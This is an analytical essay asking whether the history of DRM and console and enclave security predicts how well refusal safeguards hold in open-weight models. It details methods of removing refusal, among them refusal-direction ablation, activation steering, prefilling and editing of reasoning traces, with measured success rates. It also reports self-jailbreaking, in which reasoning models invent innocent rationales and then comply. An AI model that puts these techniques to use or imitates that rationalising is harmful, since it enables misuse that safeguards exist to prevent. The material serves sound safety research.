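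In March 2026, at the RE//verse security conference, the researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed that he had broken that start-up program by disturbing the chip's power supply at precise moments. According to Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026), the attack lets an attacker run unsigned software at every level of the console and decrypt its games and firmware. Microsoft can't patch the flaw, because the start-up program is part of the silicon.

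The attack requires physical possession of the console and custom electronics. Semiconductor Engineering puts its success rate at about one in 10,000 attempts, after millions of trial runs to find reliable settings. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* says it works only on the original model and is impractical for widespread use. The Xbox One went unhacked for more than 12 years, until long after its successor had gone on sale.

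Those years are only partly evidence of good engineering, because hobbyists and pirates had less reason to attack the Xbox One than to attack rival consoles. Since 2016 Microsoft has let owners run their own programs in a separate developer mode, and it also sells many of its games for PCs.

Newer consoles did worse in 2026. *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End* (Barr, 2026) reports that the first big PlayStation 5 jailbreak, a modification that lifts the maker's restrictions, appeared in September, almost six years after the console's release. It worked on a wide range of system versions and let owners play games without paying. Sony responded with an update that players must install to use online features and released two more in October, but owners who stay offline can ignore all three.

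*Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports that the Switch 2, released in June 2025, has been jailbroken too, with help from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, though the jailbreak has limitations and isn't a one-click hack. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) attributes much of the recent wave of console modification to people with little expertise who use AI tools. News reports can't establish how much difference the tools made. But any protection that relies on a shortage of skilled attackers, as Denuvo did, will weaken if AI can supply the skill.

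### Secure processors

Chip makers have tried to give ordinary computers something like a console's security chip. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor where a program can run without letting the operating system read its data. Genkin and Garman report in *SGX.Fail* that Intel's version, SGX, has been present on most PCs with Intel-style processors since 2016. SGX also offers attestation, in which a key inside the processor signs a statement that a genuine Intel chip is running a particular program. A company can wait to receive that statement before it sends the program any secrets.

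In 2022, *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed* surveyed published attacks on SGX and studied two products that relied on it. PowerDVD used SGX to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on PCs, and Secret Network, a blockchain, used it to keep transactions confidential. Intel had issued fixes for the known flaws, but neither product met its security goals.

Part of the trouble was that fixes reached people's computers slowly. A company could refuse to serve machines that had not been updated, but it would then turn away honest customers who were waiting for a fix or did not know how to install one. Secret Network's design made the consequences worse because all participating machines held the same master key. The researchers extracted the key from a machine they controlled, and anyone else who had done so could have read every private transaction on the network.

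Chip makers have since moved this technology mainly to servers, where they call it confidential computing. It is meant to let a customer rent a computer without trusting the company that owns it. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* explains that the newer versions from Intel, AMD and Nvidia can protect entire virtual machines or graphics processors, including those that run AI models.

In autumn 2025 researchers published three physical attacks on these systems: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. WireTap extracted the attestation key from a fully trusted SGX server in under 45 minutes, according to Cyber Security News' *New WireTap Attack Break Server SGX To Exfiltrate Sensitive Data*. TEE.fail worked on servers with the newer DDR5 memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that TEE.fail's equipment cost less than $1,000 and that the attack extracted keys from Intel's and AMD's current systems, in some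 cases from fully updated machines. With such a key, an attacker could also run AI workloads on Nvidia's processors without the protection promised to the workloads' owner.

*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* identifies deterministic encryption as the design choice that all three attacks exploit. This kind of encryption turns the same data into the same encrypted text every time under a given key, so an observer can recognise repeated values without being able to decrypt them.

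SecurityWeek stresses that TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine, because the attacker has to place a device between the processor and its memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that its product is not designed to resist physical attacks and that the company plans no mitigation. SC Media reports that Intel doesn't plan one either. This position may be reasonable for servers in a guarded data centre, but it is little help to a company that wants to protect something on a computer in the attacker's home, where the attacker has physical access from the start.

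### Hiding a key in software

White-box cryptography is meant to protect a key without special hardware. The designer assumes that the attacker can read the program, watch its memory, change the program while it runs and switch off any source of randomness it uses. Payment apps and streaming services use it on devices without secure storage. Of all the protections in this section, it is the one where the attacker has the most control, and in that respect it is the closest to an open-weight model.

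The basic method dates from the early 2000s. A cipher consists of many small operations, some of which use the key. The designer replaces each operation with a lookup table that also scrambles the data. If f is the scrambling that the previous table applied and g is a new one, the table turns its input x into

g(operation(f⁻¹(x)))

Each table undoes the previous table's scrambling, performs its operation and applies new scrambling in a single step. The program therefore gives the right answer without the intermediate values ever appearing in plain form.

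Cryptographers broke the first white-box designs in 2004. *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks* (Goubin, Rivain and Wang, 2020) states that all public designs had been broken by 2020 and that no provably secure one existed. Companies responded by keeping their designs secret. The organisers of the WhibOx contest (2019) wanted to test how well such secret designs resist skilled attackers. Designers upload a program with a hidden key, and anyone can download it and try to recover the key. Both sides can stay anonymous and keep their methods secret.

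In the 2017 contest, attackers broke all 94 entries, which used the standard cipher AES. 86% fell in less than a day, and the best lasted 28 days. The 2019 contest had only 27 entries, and three were still unbroken when it closed. Goubin and colleagues later broke those three.

The contest then switched from encryption to digital signatures, which are harder to protect in this way. *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (Barbu, Beullens and colleagues, 2022) reports that none of the 97 entries in 2021 lasted longer than 35 hours. Attackers broke most of them with automated attacks, without having to work out how each design functioned. In 2024 attackers broke all 47 entries, the strongest after almost five days.

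The rules made the designers' task harder than it would be in a commercial product. Programs had to be small and fast, and designers could not update them or have a server check who was using them. On the other hand, attackers broke these programs for very little prize money. In 2021 all the winners together shared $2,000. The 2019 results suggest that a good design can resist attack for weeks, which is useful only to a company that can replace the program and its key before attackers break it.

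### The protections compared

The last column counts the time until the first serious public break, where there was one.

| Protection | What was secret | Where the secret sat | Could the defender update it? | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSS on DVDs | Player keys | Every player | No | About three years |
| AACS on high-definition discs | Player keys | Every player | Yes, for future discs | Less than a year |
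| Denuvo | How the game checks its computer | The game's code | Yes, mainly in new games | Hours to years, depending on the game |
| Anti-cheat on the player's PC | How it detects cheats | The player's PC | Yes, within days | Never complete, but some cheats worked only half the time |
| Decisions on a game's server | Game data that players don't receive | The company's computers | Yes, at any time | Out of the player's reach |
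| Xbox One, original model | Decryption keys | A custom chip | Yes, except the first start-up program | About 12 years |
| PlayStation 5 | Decryption keys | A custom chip | Yes, if the owner installs updates | Almost six years |
| Intel SGX on PCs | Attestation and encryption keys | The processor | Yes, but slowly | Repeated breaks and fixes |
| Confidential computing on servers | Attestation keys | The processor | No fix planned for physical attacks | Until 2025 |
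| White-box cryptography | A cipher or signing key | The program's code | Not during the contests | Hours to weeks |

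## Does the lesson of DRM apply to model safeguards?

The protections that lasted for years kept something out of the owner's reach, such as data on a game server or a key inside a custom chip. White-box cryptography had neither advantage, and attackers usually broke it within days. An open-weight model has neither advantage either, which suggests an argument against relying on trained refusal:

1. The attacker controls everything the safeguard depends on.
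2. The capability behind the safeguard is present in the weights in usable form.
3. The attacker can share one modified copy with everyone.
4. The developer can't update or recall the copies it has released.

Therefore refusal will not hold against a determined attacker.

The argument depends mostly on the first two premises. If the attacker controls everything and the file already contains what he wants, he only has to find the right change, and the history of copy protection suggests that he will. The other two premises explain why one person's success would matter to everyone else and why it would be permanent. Each premise faces a serious objection.

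### What is in the file

A film studio has to put the whole film on the disc, because the film is what the customer paid for, but a model developer can release a model that never learned some dangerous subject and still give nearly all users what they want. This option, which DRM lacks, is the best objection to the premise that the capability is in the weights. Tse and colleagues write that a downstream user can't reactivate a capability the model never learned, although he can try to teach it to the model or supply the missing material in the prompt.

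The objection works only where a developer can separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge. Casper and colleagues doubt that this is always possible, and give the example of attacking and defending computer systems, which require much the same skills. The objection also doesn't apply to safeguards that rely on the model's refusal rather than its ignorance. An ordinary model learned the subject first and learned to decline afterwards, so the premise is true for it.

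A second difference also favours the developer. Decrypting a film recovers it exactly, but removing refusal changes numbers that the model also uses to reason. If refusal and general ability were so entangled that an attacker lacked the resources to separate them, removing refusal would leave a useless model. There is some sign of this entanglement in reasoning models, where suppressing the refusal direction did some damage to general ability. But an attacker who wants help with one dangerous task can accept a lot of damage to the model's other abilities.

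### Copies and recalls

A model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro won't run on a laptop the way a pirated film will. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse of the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. This is a good reason to expect fewer people to benefit from a shared copy of such a model than from a shared film.

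The cost of hardware limits who can run the model, but it is not a reason to expect refusal to hold, because anyone who can afford to run the original can run the modified copy for the same money. People can also rent the hardware or pay someone else to host the copy. So the third premise is true of everyone who could have used the original model, which is a very large group for a model that runs in 16 GB of memory.

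Denuvo recovered several times by putting a better version into the next game, which a developer could cite against the last premise. Developers can likewise train stronger safeguards into their next model, and most users will move to it. But each new game is a new thing to protect, whereas an old model can still do everything it could at release, and an attacker needs only one model good enough for his purpose. Download sites could remove modified copies, but Casper and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face, which host huge numbers of models, struggle to identify the ones that break their rules.

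A developer has more influence before it releases a model's weights. Tse and colleagues describe how the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, then a wider group got access through a hosted service, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until then, Z.AI could still fix problems the testers found. Once the weights were public, the fourth premise applied to GLM-5.3 as it does to any other open-weight model.

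### Control without a key

DRM hides a secret that attackers have to find. A model's refusal has no secret key to leak, but this also means the attacker has nothing he must find. He doesn't even need to know where in the network refusal is located. Neural networks are built from smooth calculations, so standard training software can work out how a small change to each weight would affect the output. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, a 2024 paper on hiding the workings of neural networks, points out that this makes attacks much easier for anyone with access to the weights.

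The attacker can also practise in private, without risking the bans that cheat developers face. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that malicious actors may study open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed models, where monitoring makes the search harder.

Still, someone can have a program without being able to do whatever they like with it. Anyone can download software that encrypts messages with a public key, but reading its code doesn't enable them to decrypt other people's messages. If a developer could scramble a model so thoroughly that its owner could only run it, the owner would have the file but no control over the safeguard. Cryptographers call this kind of scrambling program obfuscation, and they study whether it is possible.

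### Can a program be unreadable to its owner?

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first presented in 2001) defines an ideal obfuscator by two conditions. The scrambled program must compute the same function as the original. Having the scrambled code must also not let anyone efficiently work out more than they could by only giving the program inputs and reading its outputs. The second condition makes the program a "virtual black box". Barak and colleagues proved that no method can meet both conditions for every program.

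The core of the proof uses two long, random, secret strings, a and b. Program C outputs b when its input is a, and zero for every other input. Program D runs any program it is given on input a, and outputs 1 if the result is b. People who can only query C and D will practically never guess a, so they can't tell C from a program that always outputs zero. People who have the code of both can give C to D, and D will output 1. No amount of scrambling prevents this, because the scrambled C still does the same thing. Having the code therefore reveals something that querying the programs does not. The full proof combines C and D into one program, and in its final form anyone with an equivalent program can reconstruct the entire original source code.

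Barak and colleagues extended the result in ways that matter for neural networks. It still holds if the scrambled program is only approximately right. Under widely believed assumptions, it also holds for circuits of fixed depth made of threshold gates, each of which switches on when enough of its inputs are on. A threshold gate is much like a simple artificial neuron, so a network is not exempt merely because it is made of artificial neurons.

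None of this proves that a particular language model can't be obfuscated. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and leave open whether obfuscation might work for some useful class of programs. *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) narrowed that possibility. It showed that if a weaker kind of obfuscation exists for all circuits, and the attacker may have some extra information, then black-box obfuscation is impossible even for standard tools such as pseudorandom functions, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. A trained language model is a different kind of program, and this theorem doesn't cover it either.

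The weaker kind is indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. If two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, then after iO has scrambled both, no efficient method can tell which came from which original. For example, one program might calculate (x + y)² − (x − y)² and the other 4xy, which is always equal. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed how to build iO for all programs of manageable size if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Earlier constructions relied on newly invented assumptions, many of which turned out to be false.

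Two years later, in the survey *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022) reduced the list to three assumptions with long histories. They noted that a quantum computer could break their construction, which was so complex that a practical version was still an open problem.

Even a fast version of iO would guarantee less than a model developer needs. It hides which of several equivalent programs the developer started from, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular fact stays hidden or that any particular change is difficult. If there were one version of a model from which nobody could efficiently remove refusal, applying iO to any equivalent version of the same size would make it just as resistant. But somebody would first have to show that such a version exists.

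The first premise is true in practice of every model released as an ordinary file of weights, but it hasn't been proved in general. Theory rules out a universal method for turning programs into black boxes and allows a limited kind of hiding. It doesn't settle whether a developer could protect refusal in one particular model.

Obfuscation also preserves the program's function, so even a perfect version would not stop prefilling or trace editing. An ordinary language model continues any sequence of tokens, including one in which the user has written the model's reasoning, and an obfuscated copy would do the same. To prevent these attacks, the developer would have to change which inputs the program accepts.

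### A model in a sealed box

Suppose a developer could put a reasoning model into a perfect black box and give a copy to every user. The box accepts only messages from the user. The model writes its reasoning trace inside the box, which returns only the answer. The box also keeps its own record of the conversation, so the user can't give the model a false account of what it wrote earlier.

| Interference | With open weights | With the sealed box |
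|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | The user writes the start of the trace or the answer | The box accepts only user messages |
| Trace editing | The user changes the trace and restarts the model | The trace never leaves the box |
| Fine-tuning | The user trains the weights further | The user can't reach the weights |
| Suppressing the refusal direction | The user changes the activations or weights | The user can't reach either |

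All four kinds of interference disappear, and the user can choose only the prompt. Developers usually test refusal in this setting, and it does fairly well there. The user can still try jailbreaks, train another model on the answers, or ask again. In the invented example from earlier, a user who could only send prompts got compliance in about 0.95% of attempts. If attempts were independent, he would have a 61% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500.

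A hosted service might detect 500 nearly identical requests and close the account. The box would have to count requests itself, and software alone couldn't do that, because the user could save a copy before his first attempt and restore it whenever he liked. Limiting his attempts would take hardware with a memory that he can't reset.

Apart from such monitoring, using a sealed box is like using a hosted service. The user sends messages and receives answers, and someone else has decided how the model behaves. Refusal holds up better in the box because he no longer controls the model. Unlike a hosted service, the box keeps his messages private and works without an internet connection. But he can't adapt the model to his language or trade, inspect how it works, or build a new model from it, and these are major reasons for wanting open weights.

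Several proposals aim at some part of this arrangement. Most come from companies and researchers who want to stop competitors or thieves from taking a valuable model, so how well the proposals would protect a model's refusals is a separate question.

### Locking a model to hardware

The secure weight module is the proposal closest to the sealed box. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes it as a device that would keep a model's weights and all of its computation inside a tamper-resistant boundary, with only a minimal interface for running the model. The agenda proposes it because today's trusted execution environments are not designed for sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries.

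*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues the opposite, that developers can protect weights on current hardware. In one of its examples, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 produced about 26 tokens per second inside TDX, Intel's protected environment for servers. Kimi K3.1 Pro is nearly 1,900 times as large. Size may be a temporary problem, but anyone who owns the machine can still use physical attacks such as TEE.fail.

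Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, tried cheaper methods that need no special security chip. A soft lock makes the model run slowly or inaccurately on the wrong hardware. For instance, the developer can train the model to work well at one level of numerical precision and badly at others. The team estimates that undoing such a lock takes about the same resources as fine-tuning the model.

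A hard lock scrambles the weights with a fingerprint of the device, and the authorised device unscrambles them as it runs. One such fingerprint is the number of clock cycles a graphics processor needs for a long series of additions. It has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values, and some different graphics cards have the same value. A stronger fingerprint uses tiny manufacturing differences between individual memory chips, and Clifford and colleagues consider it infeasible to reverse without the device.

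They assume the attacker has copied the model but has neither the authorised hardware nor physical access to it, and they stress that none of their locks provides security on its own. The locks are a sensible way to make a stolen model less useful. But a legitimate user of a locked model has the authorised hardware by definition, and that hardware has to unscramble the weights to use them, just as a DVD player has to decrypt the film.

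*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) calls Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor that can keep a model encrypted outside a protected environment, "a form of digital rights management for AI models". It also describes the company Taalas, which builds each chip for a single model and fixes the weights permanently in the silicon. Those weights are hard to alter, but this would protect the model's refusals only if the chip also controlled what text went into the model and nobody could get the same weights as a file.

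### Splitting a model between user and server

A developer can also keep part of the model on its own computers. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024), a method from Microsoft, assumes an attacker much like someone running an open-weight model, with unlimited physical access to the user's machine and full administrator rights. It splits the weights so that a small part holding most of the model's value stays on a trusted server, while the user's machine does most of the computing with the rest.

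The two machines have to exchange intermediate results, and these could reveal the hidden part, so the server disguises them with random noise. Suppose the user's machine has to multiply some numbers z by its share of the weights, W. The server adds noise r and sends z + r. The user's machine returns

W(z + r) = Wz + Wr

The server then subtracts Wr, which it calculated in advance, to get the result it needs. The user's machine handles only numbers that look random. Refael and colleagues call the exchange secure if the user learns no more from it than he would by questioning the complete model. They don't try to prevent him from copying the model through those questions.

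The proof covers the exchange, but it doesn't show that the part on the user's machine is useless without the rest. Refael and colleagues hypothesize that it is, and support this with experiments in which fine-tuning the exposed part restored only some of the model's performance. Casper and colleagues are less confident about split models in general. They say that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of a model, and that researchers don't yet understand how the effort required changes with the model's size or the share that is hidden.

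Hiding more of the model should make it safer. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes the more common arrangement, in which the user's device runs only a small first segment and a remote server runs everything else. This protects the developer's weights well, but it differs little from a hosted service. The two machines must also communicate for every token, which slows the model down.

Splitting the weights does not by itself protect refusal. If the server accepts any text as the model's earlier reasoning, prefilling and trace editing still work. To prevent this, the server would have to store the trace or check a signature on it, as Anthropic's hosted service does. With that addition, split deployment could offer protection that open weights can't, because the server takes part in every answer. The developer could update its part of the model, notice suspicious behavior or cut off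 a user. But the user couldn't run the model without the developer's cooperation, and Casper and colleagues say such a release is not "open-weight" in the traditional sense.

### Running a model by permission

*OML* (Cheng, Contente et al., 2024), short for open-access, monetizable and loyal, proposes a way for owners to keep control of models that people run locally. Users would have the whole model on their own machines but would need a permission token for each question. To get one, a user would send the owner a fingerprint of the question, and the owner would return a token made with its secret key. The model would answer poorly without a valid token.

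If the fingerprint hides the question, the user keeps their privacy, and the owner could still charge for answers or limit their number. But the owner can't tell harmful questions from harmless ones unless it sees the questions, as a hosted service does.

The check also has to resist removal on the user's machine. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could easily remove a simple check, so they want to build it into the model's calculations so that removing it would ruin the model. Among the methods they consider, ordinary software obfuscation is fast, but they expect a dedicated team to break it eventually. Trusted hardware has the weaknesses already described.

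Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it, offers real mathematical security. The user's machine would run an encrypted model, and only the model's owner could decrypt the answers. Cheng and colleagues put the slowdown at between 1,000 and 100,000 times, so an answer that now takes ten seconds would take about three hours to twelve days. Casper and colleagues report that existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. Since the owner has to decrypt every answer, this too would be a kind of hosted service, with the customer supplying the computing power.

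Cheng and colleagues also try to prove that iO would be enough to build a model of this kind, but their proof doesn't establish this. They compare two equivalent versions of the model, one with a check that is easy to find and one with a check that is thoroughly mixed in. Because iO makes the two indistinguishable, a method that removed the check from the first would also remove it from the second. They treat this as a contradiction, but it is one only if nobody can remove the check from the second version, which they assume without proof. A different construction might repair the theorem.

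Even an unbreakable check would leave the attacker free to train a copy on answers he had permission to get. Cheng and colleagues derive a limit on how many answers, N, the owner can safely authorise:

N < c × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here d measures how complex the model is, ε is the error an attacker would accept in his copy, δ is the chance that his training fails to reach that accuracy, and c is a constant. If the attacker will accept twice the error, the owner can authorise only about a quarter as many answers. The formula shows how the risk grows, but without a value for c it doesn't give a number for any real model.

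OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues built, can detect unauthorized use but doesn't block it. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to give secret responses to secret test questions, and could add about 1,000 such pairs with almost no loss of accuracy. At least half of the pairs survived ordinary fine-tuning. The owner can put the questions to public services that seem to be running its model and compare the results with its record of permissions. If a service skips permission for 10% of its queries, 50 test questions have a 99.5% chance of catching it, and the service then loses a deposit. This might well deter a company that sells access to an unlicensed copy. It can't catch an attacker who runs the model privately, because the owner can't query that copy.

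## How the reasoning trace shapes refusal

The user of an open-weight reasoning model can read and edit its entire reasoning trace. How much these edits weaken refusal depends on how much of the decision to refuse happens in the trace.

An ordinary chat model starts its reply without a reasoning trace, so it largely has to decide whether to refuse before it writes anything. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite earlier research which found that safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of such models' replies, and that removing one direction from their activations disabled refusal with little other damage. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that removing such a direction from the chat model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct cut refusals from 25% of test requests to none, while the model judged right and wrong about as well as before.

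A reasoning model may write pages of reasoning before it replies, and an attacker who controls the model can rewrite them. This would gain him little if the model decides whether to refuse before the trace starts. If the decision instead forms during the trace, he can control it by changing the text. The model might also reconsider the request when it begins its answer, in which case some refusals would survive a rewritten trace.

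### Holding the trace fixed

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested four open models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B are distilled, meaning they learned to reason by imitating a larger model's output. The fourth, gpt-oss-20b, learned through reinforcement learning and deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training a model to reason about safety policies. The number before "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

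The researchers gave each model 2,446 harmful or borderline requests. For each request, the model wrote five reasoning traces and then five answers after each trace. Another model scored every answer from 0 for a flat refusal to 1 for full compliance. They then compared the standard deviation of all 25 answers to a request with that of the five answers that followed a single trace. If a model always refused after one trace and always complied after another, the standard deviation would be 0.5 across both traces but zero within each, so the choice of trace would explain all of the variation.

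The table shows the averages. Its last two columns come from a later experiment on 487 requests, in which the team removed two versions of the refusal direction.

| Model | Spread of scores per request | Spread after a fixed trace | Normal refusal rate | Refusal rate without the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 | 38.7% | 0.4% or 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 | 29.8% | 3.9% or 4.1% |
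| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 | 60.0% | 7.5% or 8.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93.4% | 3.5% or 7.0% |

Fixing the trace roughly halved the spread for the two DeepSeek models, cut it by 38% for Qwen3-8B and nearly eliminated it for gpt-oss-20b. Part of this drop comes from the method, because five answers vary less on average than the 25 they belong to, especially when a model nearly always gives the same result. Individual requests provide clearer evidence. For one request, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B complied in all ten new answers after two of its traces and in none after the other three, which would be very unlikely if the trace didn't affect the outcome.

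To find where in the trace the outcome was decided, the team chose 32 requests per model for which different traces led to opposite results. They cut each trace after every sentence and had the model complete it ten times from each cut. The outcome settled gradually in gpt-oss-20b, but often after the first sentence in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where small differences in wording could change it. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning produced average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 attempts each. The same two sentences produced scores of 1.00 and 0.13 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from the same larger model but had not generated the sentences.

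Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a distilled model may learn to write traces that look like deliberation but don't guide its answers. That would matter across the field because so many safety experiments use distilled models. The comparison can't prove it, since the models also differ in size and the team chose these requests because the trace seemed to determine whether the model refused. For most requests, gpt-oss-20b refused regardless of what it wrote in its trace.

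### What removing the refusal direction costs

Refusal was harder to isolate in reasoning models than in chat models, but it was not hard to suppress. As the table shows, refusal fell below about 10% in all four models. The method did less well on 24 requests that every model had always refused, where the average compliance score ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, depending on the model and the version of the direction. With one version, about 40% of gpt-oss-20b's traces on these requests never finished, and some turned into loops or gibberish.

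The models' general ability also declined. The team gave each model three difficult tests of mathematics, science and reasoning, and scores fell in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by 5 to 30% of the original score. A model that had solved 60% of the problems would then solve between 42% and 57%. Refusal and reasoning therefore seem to depend on some of the same mechanisms inside the model, but losses of this size leave it usable, and a more careful attacker might reduce them.

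### Steering with and without a trace

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the part of refusal in a model's activations from the part in the text of its reasoning trace. They took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B always refused. Then they steered the model by pushing its activations away from refusal as it ran, and varied what happened to the trace.

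| Steering | Trace | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Original | 0% |
| On | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| On | None | 70% |
| On | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| Off | The one written under steering | 48% |

With the original trace in place, the model still had its earlier reasons for refusing, and steering produced compliance in 39% of cases. A slightly different version of the direction did little better, at 43%. Removing the trace took away those reasons without supplying new ones, and compliance rose to 70%. That increase from 39% measures how much the original trace had contributed to refusal. When the model wrote a new trace under steering, both the text and the activations pushed the model toward compliance. In the last condition, the researchers switched steering off but kept the new trace, so any remaining effect had to come from the text.

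Steering alone reversed 39% of refusals, and the new trace alone reversed 48%. Together they reversed 94%, close to the 87% sum of their separate effects. So refusal in this model depends on both the activations and the trace, and an attacker who changes only one of them leaves more than half of the refusals in place.

Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes a model more resistant to changes in its activations but opens another route for attack. For someone who owns the weights, the added resistance is mostly theoretical. The 39% result applies only if the original trace stays in place, which the researchers had to arrange deliberately. A user who steers the model and lets it run normally gets a new trace and the 94% result. The 48% result is also bad for the defender, because a trace is only text and, once generated, works on an unmodified copy of the model.

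Yang and colleagues propose a defence that detects a refusal signal in the activations and then skips the trace, so that nothing in the trace can overturn the refusal. This could help on a hosted service, but users running the model on their own machines could leave the defence out.

The experiment covers one small distilled model. With 100 requests, most of the percentages have a margin of error of about ten points, so the difference between 39% and 48% may be due to chance, but the differences between 39%, 70% and 94% are too large for that. The automatic judge agreed with human labels on only 86% of a sample of answers.

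### Deliberation or a decision already made

If a model used its reasoning trace to evaluate each request, it should sometimes switch between refusing and complying during the trace. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found few such switches in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b.

A simple classifier was trained to predict whether the model would refuse or answer, using the model's activations at the first token of the trace. Given one request that the model went on to refuse and one that it answered, the classifier ranked them correctly 84 to 95% of the time. The first token alone was almost useless for prediction, so the information was in the activations and not in the visible text. This information appeared mainly as the model finished reading the prompt.

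Next, they cut traces short and sampled eight final answers from each shortened version. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, they measured disagreement as

4q(1 − q)

which is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. With only a fifth of the trace in place, the average was already below 0.2 for every model. A split of 95 to 5 gives 0.19. Many requests are so clear-cut that any trace would end the same way, which pulls this average down, but that too suggests the trace has little to decide.

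Ri and colleagues also looked for places where the text seemed to shift from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance, or the reverse. Only 15 to 34% of traces contained such a shift. Between 71 and 92% of the shifts had no statistically significant effect on the answer, often because at least 95% of answers already went one way before the shift. Those that did have an effect nearly always moved the answer in the direction the text suggested, so real deliberation does occur, but rarely.

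Turning reasoning off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70 to 97% of requests. Where reasoning changed the outcome, it made three of the models comply more often with both harmful and harmless requests, and made gpt-oss-20b refuse both more often. It did not make any of the models better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

This is compatible with the experiments in which the trace controlled the outcome, because Ri and colleagues mostly observed traces that the models wrote for themselves. A model that leans towards refusal after reading the prompt usually writes a trace that leans the same way, and the answer follows. In the notation introduced earlier, p(trace | prompt, weights) favours traces of one kind, and p(answer | prompt, trace, weights) then nearly always gives the matching answer. The early lean therefore predicts the answer well, but an attacker can easily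 override it by supplying the trace, which skips the step in which the lean has its effect. The finding that later text rarely changes course makes this worse for the defender, because a model that seldom reconsiders the opening of its own trace is also unlikely to reconsider an opening that the attacker wrote.

Some defences used by developers insert safety reminders into the trace while the model is reasoning. Ri and colleagues tested three of these defences and found that they mostly made models refuse more of everything or had little effect. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, the most effective one cut compliance with harmful requests from 71% to 31% but raised refusals of harmless ones from 21% to 49%. A local user can run the model without the reminders, so these defences matter here mainly as evidence that more cautious text in the trace does not produce better judgment.

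### Does training for reasoning erase refusal?

Reasoning models often refuse less than the chat models they come from, even when nobody intended it. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) compared models before and after they were trained to reason on harmless material such as mathematics and code. Compliance with harmful requests rose from under 5% to between 60 and 95%. In many of these cases, the model invented an innocent explanation for the request in its trace and then answered it. In one family of models, a thousand training examples unrelated to safety were enough to cause this.

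The models could still recognize harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same requests rather than answer them, the models correctly labelled 95 to 99% as unsafe. Adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to one model's training brought its refusal rate back above 95% and left its reasoning ability largely intact. So few examples are very unlikely to have taught the model from scratch which requests are harmful.

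Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in models' internal activations. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, they trained a classifier to estimate, at each token, how strongly the activations pointed towards refusal. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the estimate rose about as high as in well-aligned ones and stayed high through most of the trace, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models such as Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop. The team traced the drop to a small group of attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling about 3% of the heads reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%.

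Yin and colleagues also found that cutting the trace short made these models refuse more often, whereas Yang and colleagues found that removing the trace made refusal easier to break. The results probably differ because Yang and colleagues used only requests that their model already refused, so the traces they removed contained reasoning in favour of refusing. A trace's effect on safety depends on the reasoning it contains.

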